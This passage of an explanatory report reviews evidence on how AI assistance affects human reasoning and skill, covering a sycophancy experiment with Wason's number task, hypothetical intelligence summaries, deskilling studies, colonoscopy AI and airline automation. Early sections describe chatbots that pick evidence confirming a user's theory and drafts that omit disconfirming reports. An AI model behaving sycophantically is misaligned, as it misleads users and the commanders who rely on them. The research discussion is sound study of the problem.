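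The survey asked people about effort and did not measure what they could do without the AI, though it is sometimes cited as evidence of lost ability. 404 Media's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Makes Human Cognition “Atrophied and Unprepared”* takes its headline from a passage in which Lee and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument about lost practice to office work. Their claim may well be true, but the survey did not test it.

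### A chatbot that finds evidence for your theory

Language models also tend to agree with their users, sometimes even when the user is wrong. Researchers call this *sycophancy*. It can make it harder to weigh competing hypotheses fairly, because an analyst who tells a model what they suspect may get back the evidence that supports it.

Psychologists have studied a human version of the problem since 1960, when Peter Wason asked people to discover a hidden rule about sets of three numbers. He told them that 2-4-6 fitted the rule, then told them whether other sets they proposed fitted it too. Most people who guessed "even numbers going up by two" tried sets such as 8-10-12, which fitted their guess. The actual rule was that the numbers increased, so these sets fitted it as well and did not reveal that the guess was wrong. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) recounts that only 6 of the 29 participants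 were right the first time they announced a rule. People who tried more sets that did not fit their guess found the rule sooner and more often.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, argue that an agreeable chatbot could mislead even a perfectly rational person. Let $p(h \mid d_0)$ be how strongly someone believes theory $h$ after some initial evidence $d_0$. The person picks one theory, $h^*$, with a probability equal to their belief in it, and tells the chatbot. The chatbot then supplies new evidence, $d_1$, of the sort one would expect if $h^*$ were true. The person treats it as independent evidence and updates their beliefs in the normal way. Averaged over all the theories they might have picked and the evidence they might have received, their new belief equals the old one:

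$$\mathbb{E}\left[p(h \mid d_0, d_1)\right] = p(h \mid d_0).$$

Suppose that 100 analysts each see a 60 percent chance that a brigade is preparing an attack and a 40 percent chance that it is on an exercise. Sixty of them tell the chatbot they suspect an attack, and forty say an exercise. The chatbot shows each analyst one report. It picks a report of ammunition deliveries 80 percent of the time for those who suspect an attack and 40 percent of the time for the others. Otherwise it picks a report of a quiet barracks. If the analysts assume that such reports would appear at these same rates before a real attack and a real exercise, the 64 who read about ammunition raise their estimate of an attack to 75 percent, and the 36 who read about the barracks lower theirs to 33. The average is still 60 percent. Many of the analysts now feel surer, even though the chatbot chose the reports based on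 what they suspected and not on what the brigade is doing.

The argument applies to people who think the chatbot is giving them a fair sample of reports. An analyst who knew that it was choosing reports to suit them could give that evidence less weight.

Batista and Griffiths gave 557 people a version of Wason's task, in which people try to work out the rule behind a set of three numbers, with a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. Participants saw 2-4-6, stated a theory and rated their confidence in it. The chatbot then showed them another set and they repeated the process, for three rounds in all. The true rule was that all three numbers were even. With the ordinary chatbot, 5.9 percent of participants found the rule, and average confidence rose by 5.4 points out of 100. When the chatbot showed sets from a random list of even numbers, 29.5 percent found it, and average confidence fell by 56.8 points,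 which was appropriate because most of their theories were wrong.

Dropout rates differed between the groups, which could have distorted the comparison. In the group with random sets, 16.1 percent never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8 percent of those whose chatbot had instructions to confirm their theories. But even if everyone missing from the random group had failed, about a quarter of that group would still have found the rule, four times the rate with the ordinary chatbot.

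The choice of examples may matter more than flattery. Participants whose chatbot was told to praise them and make them feel intelligent did no worse than those who used the ordinary one, and 11.8 percent of them found the rule. The ordinary chatbot's examples were not false, since every set it was meant to show fitted the true rule. An analyst who has learned to ignore compliments could therefore still be misled by which reports the model brings up.

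Asking the model to argue against the draft might help an analyst less than reading a few reports picked at random. The experiment tested a similar approach, using a chatbot instructed to show sets that contradicted the participant's theory. Of its users, 14.1 percent found the rule, which is better than with the ordinary chatbot but only half the rate with random sets. A model that attacks one theory at a time still chooses evidence based on that theory. The experiment is weak evidence about analysts, though, because it was a number game that took most people about five minutes. Participants also couldn't propose sets of their own, whereas an analyst can usually go back to the original reports.

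### From forty reports to one sentence

An assessment could omit a crucial fact, such as that the field hospital had not moved. Suppose 40 reports about the brigade arrive over two days, and an analyst asks a language model for a one-page summary. Most describe activity, such as the fuel trucks, the intercepted call and an informant's story. One is a routine list of medical units, which places the brigade's hospital at its home base. The model leaves out the list because it contains no news and does not mention the brigade's intentions.

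An analyst who suspects an attack asks the model to draft an assessment of the signs that one is coming. The model assembles the reports that support the suspicion and simplifies the descriptions of their sources. An informant who was right last year but wrong in the spring becomes "a source with direct access", which is true but much less useful because it leaves out the informant's record.

The analyst then carefully compares each sentence of the draft with the report it cites and finds them all accurate. This check would have caught an invented fact or a misread date, but it can't reveal that the hospital is missing, because no sentence mentions it. To find the omission, the analyst would have to reread all 40 reports, which is the work the model was supposed to save, or ask what else should be visible before an attack and look for it.

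A section chief cuts the assessment to a paragraph, and the briefing officer cuts the paragraph to a sentence saying, with moderate confidence, that the brigade will probably attack within three days. Based on the earlier figures, the estimate should have been a one-in-three chance of an attack. The commander asks whether any evidence points the other way, and the analyst truthfully replies that the summary contains none.

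The foreword to Pfaff's *Fighting with Data* (2026), a study of AI in military command, says the central challenge is to determine when commanders should trust conclusions that machines have helped to produce. In this example, the commander has very little basis for deciding, because the sentence would read the same if the analyst had considered the hospital and had a good reason to disregard it.

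People lost reports this way long before language models existed. An exhausted analyst with 40 reports might never reach the list of medical units, and section chiefs have always cut paragraphs. But an analyst who had read the list might remember it when the commander asked, which an analyst who had read only the summary could not do.

A model might also do better than the exhausted analyst. It can read all 40 reports in seconds and, if asked where the brigade's supporting units are, may find the hospital at once. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) argue in *Beyond Targeting* that armed forces have yet to exploit AI's potential in military decisions other than targeting. They open with the 18th Airborne Corps's claim about its 20-person cell, but that claim concerns labour and speed, not whether analysts with a model miss fewer important reports than analysts without one. An agency could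 test this by giving both groups the same old case, with a known outcome and one decisive report buried in the file.

### Two analysts, one model

A headquarters that worries about such omissions might ask a second analyst for an assessment. Suppose that an attack and an exercise are equally likely at first, and that each analyst is right 80 percent of the time. If the two work independently and both predict an attack, the chance that they are right is

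$$\frac{0.8^2}{0.8^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 94\%.$$

If both analysts have adopted the same model's draft, the second assessment repeats the first, and the chance stays at 80 percent. The commander sees two analysts in agreement whether or not they used the same draft.

Most real cases lie between these two. If each analyst is wrong with probability $p$ and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the chance that both are wrong is $p^2 + \rho p(1-p)$. If $p$ is 20 percent, that chance is 4 percent for independent analysts, 12 percent when the correlation is 0.5, and 20 percent when they always err together. Analysts were never fully independent, since they read the same reporting and went to the same schools. A shared model adds another common cause of error, which readers of their work may not know about.

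None of the work discussed here measured $\rho$ for analysts who share a model, but there is indirect evidence that it would rise. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews research on whether these models make people write and think more alike. In one study it cites, people who used ChatGPT came up with more ideas, and more detailed ones, but the ideas were less varied in meaning. In another, people who wrote with a model built to favour one side of a question shifted their stated opinions towards that side.

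The review contains no new experiment, and Grimmett, in an article for the University of Southern California, describes the version published in a journal in March 2026 as an opinion paper. Much of the review's evidence concerns essays and creative ideas, where variety is valuable in itself. In intelligence work, variety is useful mainly because it exposes mistakes. Analysts lose nothing by agreeing on the right answer, but if the model they share is wrong and none of them has reasoned differently, the error can go unnoticed. Sourati and colleagues also cite theoretical work showing that decisions across a whole system can get worse when everyone adopts the same algorithm, even an excellent one.

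Dehghani told Defense One that models favour step-by-step reasoning, and that this may discourage experienced analysts from using the intuition they need to spot rare exceptions. He offered no test of this on analysts. There is also good reason to make analysts spell out their steps, because other people can't inspect a gut feeling. Still, a hunch that something is missing may prompt an analyst to look for a field hospital.

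He also said that the models remove clues about who wrote a text. A reader who knows the analysts may know that one of them often raises false alarms and another almost never uses the word "probably". If a model drafts for both, their assessments will sound alike, and the reader loses a way of judging them that no formal standard records.

Because of sycophancy, a shared model won't always make analysts agree. If one analyst tells it that an attack is coming and another says it is only an exercise, each may receive a well-sourced draft supporting their view. The commander would then see what looks like a dispute over the evidence, even though the drafts disagree only because the analysts began by telling the model different things.

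## Do people do worse once the AI is taken away?

Shaw and Nave measured how well people reason when they have a chatbot available. Other teams have given civilians an AI, taken it away and tested them against people who never had it. Those who had used the AI usually did worse, though some of the differences were small and one team found that they did better.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied programmers. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied pupils at a Turkish high school, and Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, used logic puzzles. All four teams randomly assigned people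 to use AI or not and tested them in that same session.

| Experiment | People and task | Use of the AI | Comparison group | Unaided result, AI group against comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, first | 305 adults, fractions | 12 problems | Same problems, no help | 57% against 74% correct |
| Liu and colleagues, second | 585 adults, fractions | 11 problems | Same problems, with worked examples | 71% against 77% correct |
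| Liu and colleagues, third | 168 adults, reading comprehension | 5 problems | Same problems, with general tips | 76% against 89% correct |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 programmers, unfamiliar code library | Up to 35 minutes | Same tasks, no AI | 50% against 67% on a quiz |
| Bastani and colleagues | Nearly 1,000 pupils, mathematics | Practice period in four 90-minute lessons | Same problems, with notes and textbook | About 27% against 32% in exams |
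| Wu and colleagues | 124 graduates, logic puzzles | 20 minutes | Same kind of puzzles, no AI | Equal accuracy, but 112 against 92 seconds per puzzle where AI was cheap |

### A low score can have three causes

Suppose analysts who have used launcher-detection software for a year find 70 of 100 launchers when working without it, while similar analysts who never had it find 80. If both groups found 70 at the start of the year, the users lost no skill but missed the improvement the others got from practice. If both groups found 80 at the start, the users lost skill. But if the users find 80 again as soon as the test counts towards promotion, they had the skill all along and were not trying.

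A researcher who tests both groups only at the end of the year sees the same ten-point gap in every case. Testing people before they get the software helps show whether they lost a skill or failed to learn it. Giving them a good reason to try on the unaided test makes it less likely that a low score reflects lack of effort. To find out whether a drop in scores lasts, the researcher has to test people again days or weeks later, preferably after a chance to warm up. None of the four teams did all of this.

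### Ten minutes of help with fractions

In the first experiment by Liu and colleagues, people worked through problems such as $(\frac{7}{8} - \frac{1}{2}) \times \frac{5}{6}$. The AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, and the researchers had already given it the solutions, so people could get an answer just by typing "answer?". After 12 problems the researchers removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. The AI group got 57 percent of these right, compared with 74 percent for the comparison group.

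The true gap is probably smaller than 17 points. To exclude people who could not do basic fractions, the researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group could pass this check by copying the AI's answers. Exclusions, including some for inattention, removed 43 of the 163 people in the comparison group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. The AI group therefore kept many of the weakest people, who would have been dropped from the comparison group.

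Liu and colleagues acknowledged the problem and corrected it in their second experiment by testing everyone on three easy fraction questions before introducing the AI. The gap shrank to 6 points but was still statistically significant, and it remained when they looked only at people who had answered all three questions correctly.

Some of the remaining gap may come from missed practice. One of the three test problems was identical to one from the practice round. People in the comparison group had solved it themselves or seen the solution after getting it wrong, while many in the AI group had presumably copied the AI's answer.

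The third experiment is the closest to an analyst's work. Participants read two short texts that disagreed, for instance about whether a chemical trace in old bones proves that people farmed maize, and chose how one writer would respond to the other. Those who used the AI for the first five questions got 76 percent right on the next three, which they answered alone, compared with 89 percent in the comparison group. Five questions can't have taught the comparison group much about reading, so missed practice is a less convincing explanation here than it is for fractions. But the experiment had only 168 participants, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

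### Did they stop trying?

Participants could skip any problem. In the first experiment, the AI group skipped 20 percent of the test problems and the comparison group skipped 11 percent. In the second experiment, which was the largest, the figures were 10 and 7 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the reading experiment, they were 8 and 1 percent.

Skipping a problem may reflect ability as well as effort. Liu and colleagues treat it as a measure of persistence that does not depend on ability, because wrong answers carried no penalty. But people who don't know how to do a problem have more reason to skip it, since trying takes time and everyone got the same pay.

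Skipped problems, which the researchers counted as wrong, also explain only part of the lower scores. Even if people would have solved every extra problem they skipped, that would account for only about half of the gap in each experiment. The other half consists of wrong answers, which could come from people who tried and failed or who hardly tried.

The researchers suggest, but did not test, that getting answers in seconds changes people's sense of how long a task should take, so that working alone feels like more effort than it used to. For a headquarters, this would be a different problem from lost skill. An officer who finds unaided work tedious in quiet periods might do it perfectly well in a crisis, but would get less practice beforehand.

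Effort can greatly affect results in experiments like this. The money and feedback in Shaw and Nave's third experiment raised unaided accuracy by more than any gap Liu and colleagues found. Liu and colleagues could have cheaply tested how much of the effect an incentive could remove by offering one for the last three problems.

In the second experiment, test scores also varied with how people said they had used the AI. The 61 percent of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers got 65 percent of the test problems right. Those who had asked for hints or clarification got 76 percent, about the same as the comparison group. The 37 people who said they had not used the AI at all got 89 percent, 12 points more than the comparison group. Both groups had worked without AI, so it can hardly have caused that difference. These 37 people were probably more able or more motivated to begin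 with, and the three easy questions were too crude to show it. The same could be true of the people who asked for hints, so their scores don't establish that asking for hints protects people.

It is also unclear whether all participants followed the rules. In an early pilot by Shen and Tamkin, 35 percent of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after clearer warnings. Shen and Tamkin then switched recruitment platforms and used screen recordings to check. Liu and colleagues asked their participants, who worked online and unsupervised, not to use outside help. Cheating could have made the gap look larger or smaller, depending on which group did more of it.

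### A test before and after

Wu and colleagues paid people for correct answers and tested them before and after they had the AI. Each puzzle gave five clues to the order of six objects. For 20 minutes between the tests, people in two of the three groups could pay to see where one object belonged. Each request cost 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in the other, a difference of about one cent.

Every group got better at the puzzles. The number of objects placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 in the group without AI, 1.66 in the group with the more expensive AI and 1.32 in the group with the cheaper AI. Without the first test, the cheaper-AI group's smaller gain might have looked like lost skill, because its final speed was lower.

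Even this difference is uncertain. The researchers tested only whether the cheap-AI group improved less, and they accepted a one-in-ten risk of a false positive, twice the usual level. The groups were equally accurate at the end. The cheap-AI group was clearly slower, but the group with the more expensive AI took 87 seconds per puzzle, slightly less than the group with no AI.

People who worked alone for longer before asking for help also tended to improve more, while the number of requests made no difference. But people chose how long to work alone, so those who waited longer may have improved more because they were keener on puzzles.

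When Wu and colleagues used people's performance in the middle period to predict how they would do alone, they overestimated those who had used the AI and underestimated those who had not. The errors were small, but a commander who sees only a staff's assisted performance could similarly overestimate how well they would do without the AI.

### Finishing the task without learning it

Junior analysts may be more at risk of never acquiring a skill than of losing one. Shen and Tamkin tested how people learn a new skill with AI, using programmers who knew the language Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. They gave the programmers two tasks. 26 people had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution to both, and 26 had no AI. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

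According to Anthropic, which supported the work through a fellowship programme, the AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the comparison group 67 percent. The AI did not save a statistically significant amount of time. Everyone with the AI finished the second task, while four people in the comparison group did not, but the comparison group still learned more on average. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding faults in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without the AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which is roughly what Bainbridge would have predicted.

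People used the AI in very different ways. The four who had it write everything averaged 39 percent on the quiz. Two others also had it write the code but then asked questions until they understood it, and they averaged 86 percent. An average of two people is weak evidence, but the gap suggests that two users can hand in the same machine-written work and understand it to very different degrees.

In the Turkish school, the researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practise with or without a chatbot based on GPT-4. Pupils practised after a teacher reviewed the topic, then took an exam with no help. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports that pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 percent higher than the comparison group in practice and 17 percent lower in the exam. The exam counted towards their final grades, so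 they are less likely to have simply stopped trying. But practice marks counted too, which gave pupils a reason to copy answers. Analysts have a similar reason to copy if their organisation rewards them for the number of reports they finish.

Shen and Tamkin also describe their effect as 17 percent, but theirs is a gap in percentage points (and closer to 15, since it was 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz). The pupils' scores fell from about 32 to 27 out of 100, a drop of 17 percent but only 5.4 points. Relative to the spread of individual scores, the school effect was about 0.2 standard deviations, the same as in the second fractions experiment, while the effect on programmers was 0.74. The effect in the 20-person programming pilot was even larger, at 1.7. The tasks differ, but small experiments often exaggerate effects, so 0.2 may be a better guide to what a short period of AI use does.

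The chatbot gave the pupils the right answer only about half the time, so it might have harmed them by teaching them mistakes. To check this, Bastani and colleagues matched each exam problem with a similar practice problem. The harm was not clearly greater on exam problems where the chatbot had tended to make reasoning errors on the matching practice problem. The researchers concluded that pupils had mainly used it as a crutch.

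### A tutor that holds back the answer

Other classes in the same school used a version instructed to give hints without revealing the whole solution. It also had the correct solution to each problem and teachers' notes on common mistakes. During practice sessions, these pupils scored 127 percent higher than the comparison group. In the exam, they scored 0.4 points lower out of 100, which is no real difference.

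The tutor therefore removed nearly all of the harm, but pupils who used it learned no more than those with a textbook, even though they had done more than twice as well during practice. Pupils with the tutor wrongly believed they had done better in the exam, and those with the ordinary chatbot did not notice that they had done worse. If analysts are no better at judging their own learning, asking them whether they have kept their skills will not reveal much.

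Contractor and Reyes (2026) got a more favourable result in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic under supervision and write an essay, with or without AI. Those with AI did better on an unaided test straight afterwards and kept a smaller advantage a week later. The gains lasted among students who used the AI as a tutor but faded among those who had it write for them.

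The result may differ because the tasks were different. Students with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and looking things up, which is a good way to learn about a new topic. Someone practising fractions has nothing to look up and improves mainly by doing them. An analyst posted to an unfamiliar region might learn its politics faster with a chatbot but get less practice at deciding which informant to believe. The analyst would then do better on an exam about the region but have weaker judgement than someone who had worked without the chatbot.

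### Studies that last for months

A few studies cover longer periods, but they are weaker evidence about skill. The best known is an essay-writing study at MIT by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), which recorded the brain activity of 54 adults. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) says that participants wrote in three 20-minute sessions over four months. Those who used a language model were worse at quoting their essays immediately afterwards, and the recordings showed weaker connections between signals from different parts of their brains.

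People find it harder to quote a sentence they did not compose, and a brain that does less of a task may show less of the activity that goes with it. Neither finding shows that the person has lost an ability. Only 18 people returned for a further session, in which those who had used the model wrote without it and the others wrote with it. Jolakoski and colleagues point out that the results do not establish lasting damage, and three sessions amount to only an hour of writing.

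*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students and staff at a German institute three times over six months. Daily use of AI rose from 52 to 96 percent. The three rounds had 21, 36 and 23 participants, some of them new each time, and relied largely on self-reports. Participants also attempted a set of problems, with accuracy ranging from 95 percent on the easiest to 48 percent on the hardest. The study had no comparison group and never took ChatGPT away, so it can't show what people could do without it.

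The longest record comes from students using a commercial learning platform. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses millions of interactions from the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release and concludes that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on mathematics problems and what they learned from them. This supports the short experiments with evidence from outside the laboratory. But the students weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so the researchers inferred its effect by comparing problems that AI could easily solve with others, and supervised work with unsupervised. The conclusion holds only if nothing else changed those differences.

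This evidence is mostly about people who were still learning. Researchers can only show deskilling by following people who were already skilled, as the studies of doctors who perform colonoscopies try to do.

### Why ten minutes can't be multiplied into years

The loss in people's unaided scores must level off over repeated sessions with an AI. At 6 percentage points per session, someone who began at 77 percent would be unable to solve any fractions after 13 sessions. Where the loss levels off depends on how much people recover between sessions.

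Let $L$ be the points a person loses in each session and $r$ the share of their total loss that they recover before the next one. The loss stops growing when each recovery cancels out the next session's loss. If $D$ is the total loss at that point,

$$rD = L, \quad \text{so} \quad D = \frac{L}{r}.$$

If $L$ is 6 points, a person who recovers completely overnight is never more than 6 points down. One who recovers half is eventually 12 points down, and one who recovers a tenth is eventually 60 points down. Liu and colleagues estimated $L$, but they tested everyone immediately, so they could not estimate $r$. They say they do not know whether the effect lasts for hours or builds up with daily use. $L$ could also change over time, as people learn when to ask for help or stop attempting the work themselves.

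Both the loss of skill and its recovery would be different in military service. Analysts have usually practised their work far more than online volunteers have practised fractions, which may make their skills harder to lose. Some analysts will also work without AI during exercises or when a network fails, which could restore some of the skill they lose. But a skill that takes years to build may take longer to recover than a school method that comes back after a few examples.

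Analysts' software may also leave less room for independent effort than a chatbot does. People in these experiments could ignore the AI, ask it for a hint or try the problem first, and those who did so generally scored better afterwards. Shen and Tamkin suspect that tools which act without waiting for a question would harm learning more, because working out what to ask takes some thought. An analyst who opens an image with the boxes already drawn on it gets the AI's answer without having to ask for it.

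## Do experienced professionals lose skill over months and years?

Some of the best evidence about people who already have a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The doctor is looking for *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can draw boxes around suspicious spots on the live video, much as a launcher detector does on an aerial image. The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

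In the best-known study, experienced endoscopists' unaided detection rate fell by about a fifth within months after they began using AI. Later studies found no clear decline, and it is doubtful that the first study measured a loss of skill. Older research on airline pilots suggests that manual control of the aircraft holds up fairly well and that the mental skills needed for flying decline more.

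### Four Polish clinics

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. The AI then came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 from AI-off days in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre, when the doctors were getting used to the software. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of examinations before and 22.4 percent after. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the true fall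 could be small.

Patients were not randomly assigned to the two periods. Their median age dropped from 62 to 59, which would lower detection, and the share of men rose from 38 to 45 percent, which would raise it. The doctors found adenomas in 35.6 percent of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8 percent of younger ones. But for age to explain the whole decline, the share of older patients would have had to fall by 29 percentage points, which is very unlikely when the median age fell by only three years. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the estimate.

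The researchers had no record of why people came for more than a third of the examinations, and the reasons may well have changed. On January 1, 2022, Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of diagnostic examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382.

In the second period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations with AI, less than they had found without it a few months earlier. Detection fell both with and without AI, as it would have if the new patients had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that using AI had made the doctors worse at finding adenomas and that the software made up for part of the loss. They add that the same effect might exaggerate the benefit of AI in randomised trials if doctors in the comparison group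 also use AI on other days. The figures fit either explanation. Data from a similar clinic that had no AI in the same months would have shown whether detection was falling anyway.

Critics also point out that other measures did not clearly fall. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), a review of how AI compares with human experts, describes this as hard to reconcile with skill loss. But the average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or 20 percent, close to the 21 percent fall in the main measure. The fall in the average was not statistically significant, probably because the number varies so much between patients. The number of advanced adenomas, which are larger or more abnormal, stayed at about 0.06 per examination. If the doctors did get worse, they were probably missing small growths and still finding the most dangerous ones.

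The decline was also uneven. Detection fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent among the five women endoscopists and from 25.2 to 22.4 percent among the 14 men, so the women account for about two-thirds of the missing detections. Detection fell by 12 and 8 points at the two centres with the highest initial rates, and by about 4 and 1 points at the other two. Some of this may be *regression to the mean*, as Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge. A centre that had an unusually good three months, partly by luck, will probably look worse in the next three, whatever equipment it uses.

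### Less practice, or a different way of looking?

Lack of practice is a poor explanation for the Polish result, because the doctors never stopped working unaided. Among the examinations the researchers counted, each doctor averaged about 34 without AI in the second period, compared with 42 in the first. Someone with decades of experience is very unlikely to lose a fifth of their detection rate by doing eight fewer examinations.

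Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. If they are right, the doctors could still find the growths but were not looking as hard, much like the people in the fractions experiments who may have stopped trying.

Another possibility is that the endoscopists had changed how they searched the screen. In a letter to the journal, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite research in which endoscopists' eyes travelled less far across the screen when AI was on. They infer that people using these systems wait for the software's markings and stop searching systematically. A doctor who kept this habit on days without AI would be waiting for markings that would not appear. Such a habit could form within weeks, which fits the timing better than a slow loss of skill. It might also disappear quickly.

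Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the Polish study, prefer the term *skill reallocation* to *deskilling*. They argue that when AI reliably watches for growths, doctors may sensibly spend more attention on other tasks, such as exposing hidden parts of the bowel wall. They say the Polish study shows this already happening. But the study found only a fall in detection, showed no improvement elsewhere, and did not record how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

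In a reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their study as a way of generating hypotheses and call for rigorous trials. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* also treats the study as an early signal. The study was the only one on retained skill among the nine that the review appraised in detail.

### When the AI goes away for good

A Norwegian trial came closer to testing for lasting loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Six of the doctors had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp (any growth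 on the bowel wall) at least 5 millimetres across.

The experienced doctors found one in 28.3 percent of examinations before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterwards. None of these differences is statistically significant. Given sampling error, their true rate afterwards could have been about 23 to 31 percent. A fall of three or four points would be within that range, while a six-point fall like the Polish one would be just outside it.

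The AI did not help these doctors while they had it, which limits what the trial can show about deskilling. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have disliked the software and used it half-heartedly, and a few found its sound alerts disturbing. Doctors who paid little attention to the software would lose little by giving it up. The Norwegian result is therefore less reassuring about relying on AI than about being exposed to it.

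The less experienced doctors did benefit while they had AI. Their rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent, then fell to 36.3 percent after the AI was removed. Once the researchers allowed for which doctor did each examination, the rate in the last phase was almost the same as in the first. The raw rates are hard to compare because three of the seven doctors did only 14 to 25 examinations in the last phase, and two of those three had the lowest rates in the group from the start.

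Even that result may overstate these doctors' unaided skill. Their patients in the last phase had a median age of 61, up from 56, and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease. Both changes make polyps more likely, and the published comparison of these two phases apparently does not adjust for them. The doctors also had well over a year between the phases to improve with ordinary experience. Together, these changes could hide a modest loss of unaided skill, although the trial has no positive evidence of one.

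The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right, because the studies measured doctors at different stages of AI use. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that any deskilling may wear off once people stop using the tool. They could also have missed a short dip, because they averaged each doctor's results over the whole last phase, which was meant to include at least 100 examinations. And because they counted only polyps of 5 millimetres or more, they could not detect a loss confined to smaller ones, where the Polish doctors seem to have lost the most.

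Another study covered 53 endoscopists over three years at one hospital that had put AI in half of its examination rooms. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who had started with high detection rates kept improving in their unaided examinations, and those who had started with low rates showed no significant change. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal. Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious, because doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI. The doctors who improved might have improved even more without the software.

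### Doctors who learned with AI

In one study, new endoscopists who had trained with AI later did better at unaided examinations than those who had trained without it. This is the opposite of never-skilling, the danger that beginners who rely on AI never learn the skill themselves. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. After at least 500 supervised training colonoscopies, each doctor was assessed on their first 1,000 examinations without AI. Those who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5 percent of patients, compared with 30.3 percent for the others. They also found more sessile lesions, flat growths that are easy to overlook (12.5 against 7.1 percent).

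This result is less certain than the 6,000 patients suggest, because the study compares two ways of training doctors and had only six doctors. Even the clearest possible result, with all three AI-trained doctors outperforming the other three, would happen by chance one time in 20 if the training made no difference. Orzeszko and colleagues cite earlier research in which trainees' detection rates ranged from 14 to 36 percent, so a gap of five percentage points between two groups of three could easily come from differences between the individual doctors. The trainees also had different mentors.

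The AI could still plausibly have helped. It can mark only what the camera shows, so the trainee has to steer the tube, clean the view and look behind each fold. A box around something the trainee has overlooked gives immediate feedback. Orzeszko and colleagues think that even false alarms may have helped, because checking them taught trainees to look carefully. The AI-trained doctors did later spend about a minute longer on each inspection, although the times were missing for 38 percent of examinations. A chatbot that writes a whole program or assessment leaves its user much less to do, so we can infer little from this result about the effects of using one.

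### What airline pilots kept and lost

Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades. Casner and colleagues (2014) put 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much of the flying the automation did. The pilots, even those who said they rarely practised, could still control the aircraft by hand and scan the instruments reasonably well. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed. Margondai and colleagues regard this as the best-established model of what automation does to skill.

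Casner and colleagues tested the pilots at only one point in their careers, though, and had no scores from before the pilots flew automated aircraft, so keeping track of position without a map may always have been the harder task. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying also did worse at the mental tasks, which suggests that attention matters as well as practice. An officer who follows closely what the software is doing might therefore keep more of the skill than one who checks it only occasionally.

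Other researchers have found that pilots' manual control does suffer. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite Haslbeck and Hörmann (2016) as evidence that automation has diminished pilots' manual skills. In that study, long-haul pilots, who make few landings, flew a manual approach less precisely than short-haul pilots, who make many. Recent practice predicted precision better than total experience did. Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) had also found that airline pilots' handling of the controls was related to how much they had flown by hand very recently.

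These findings do not necessarily contradict Casner's. A pilot can drift further from the ideal path than a colleague and still satisfy an examiner. Long-haul and short-haul pilots also have different working lives, so practice may not explain the whole gap. If practice does explain most of it, long experience protects skill less than people might expect, and a colonel who planned operations by hand for 15 years may be rusty after two years of having software do it.

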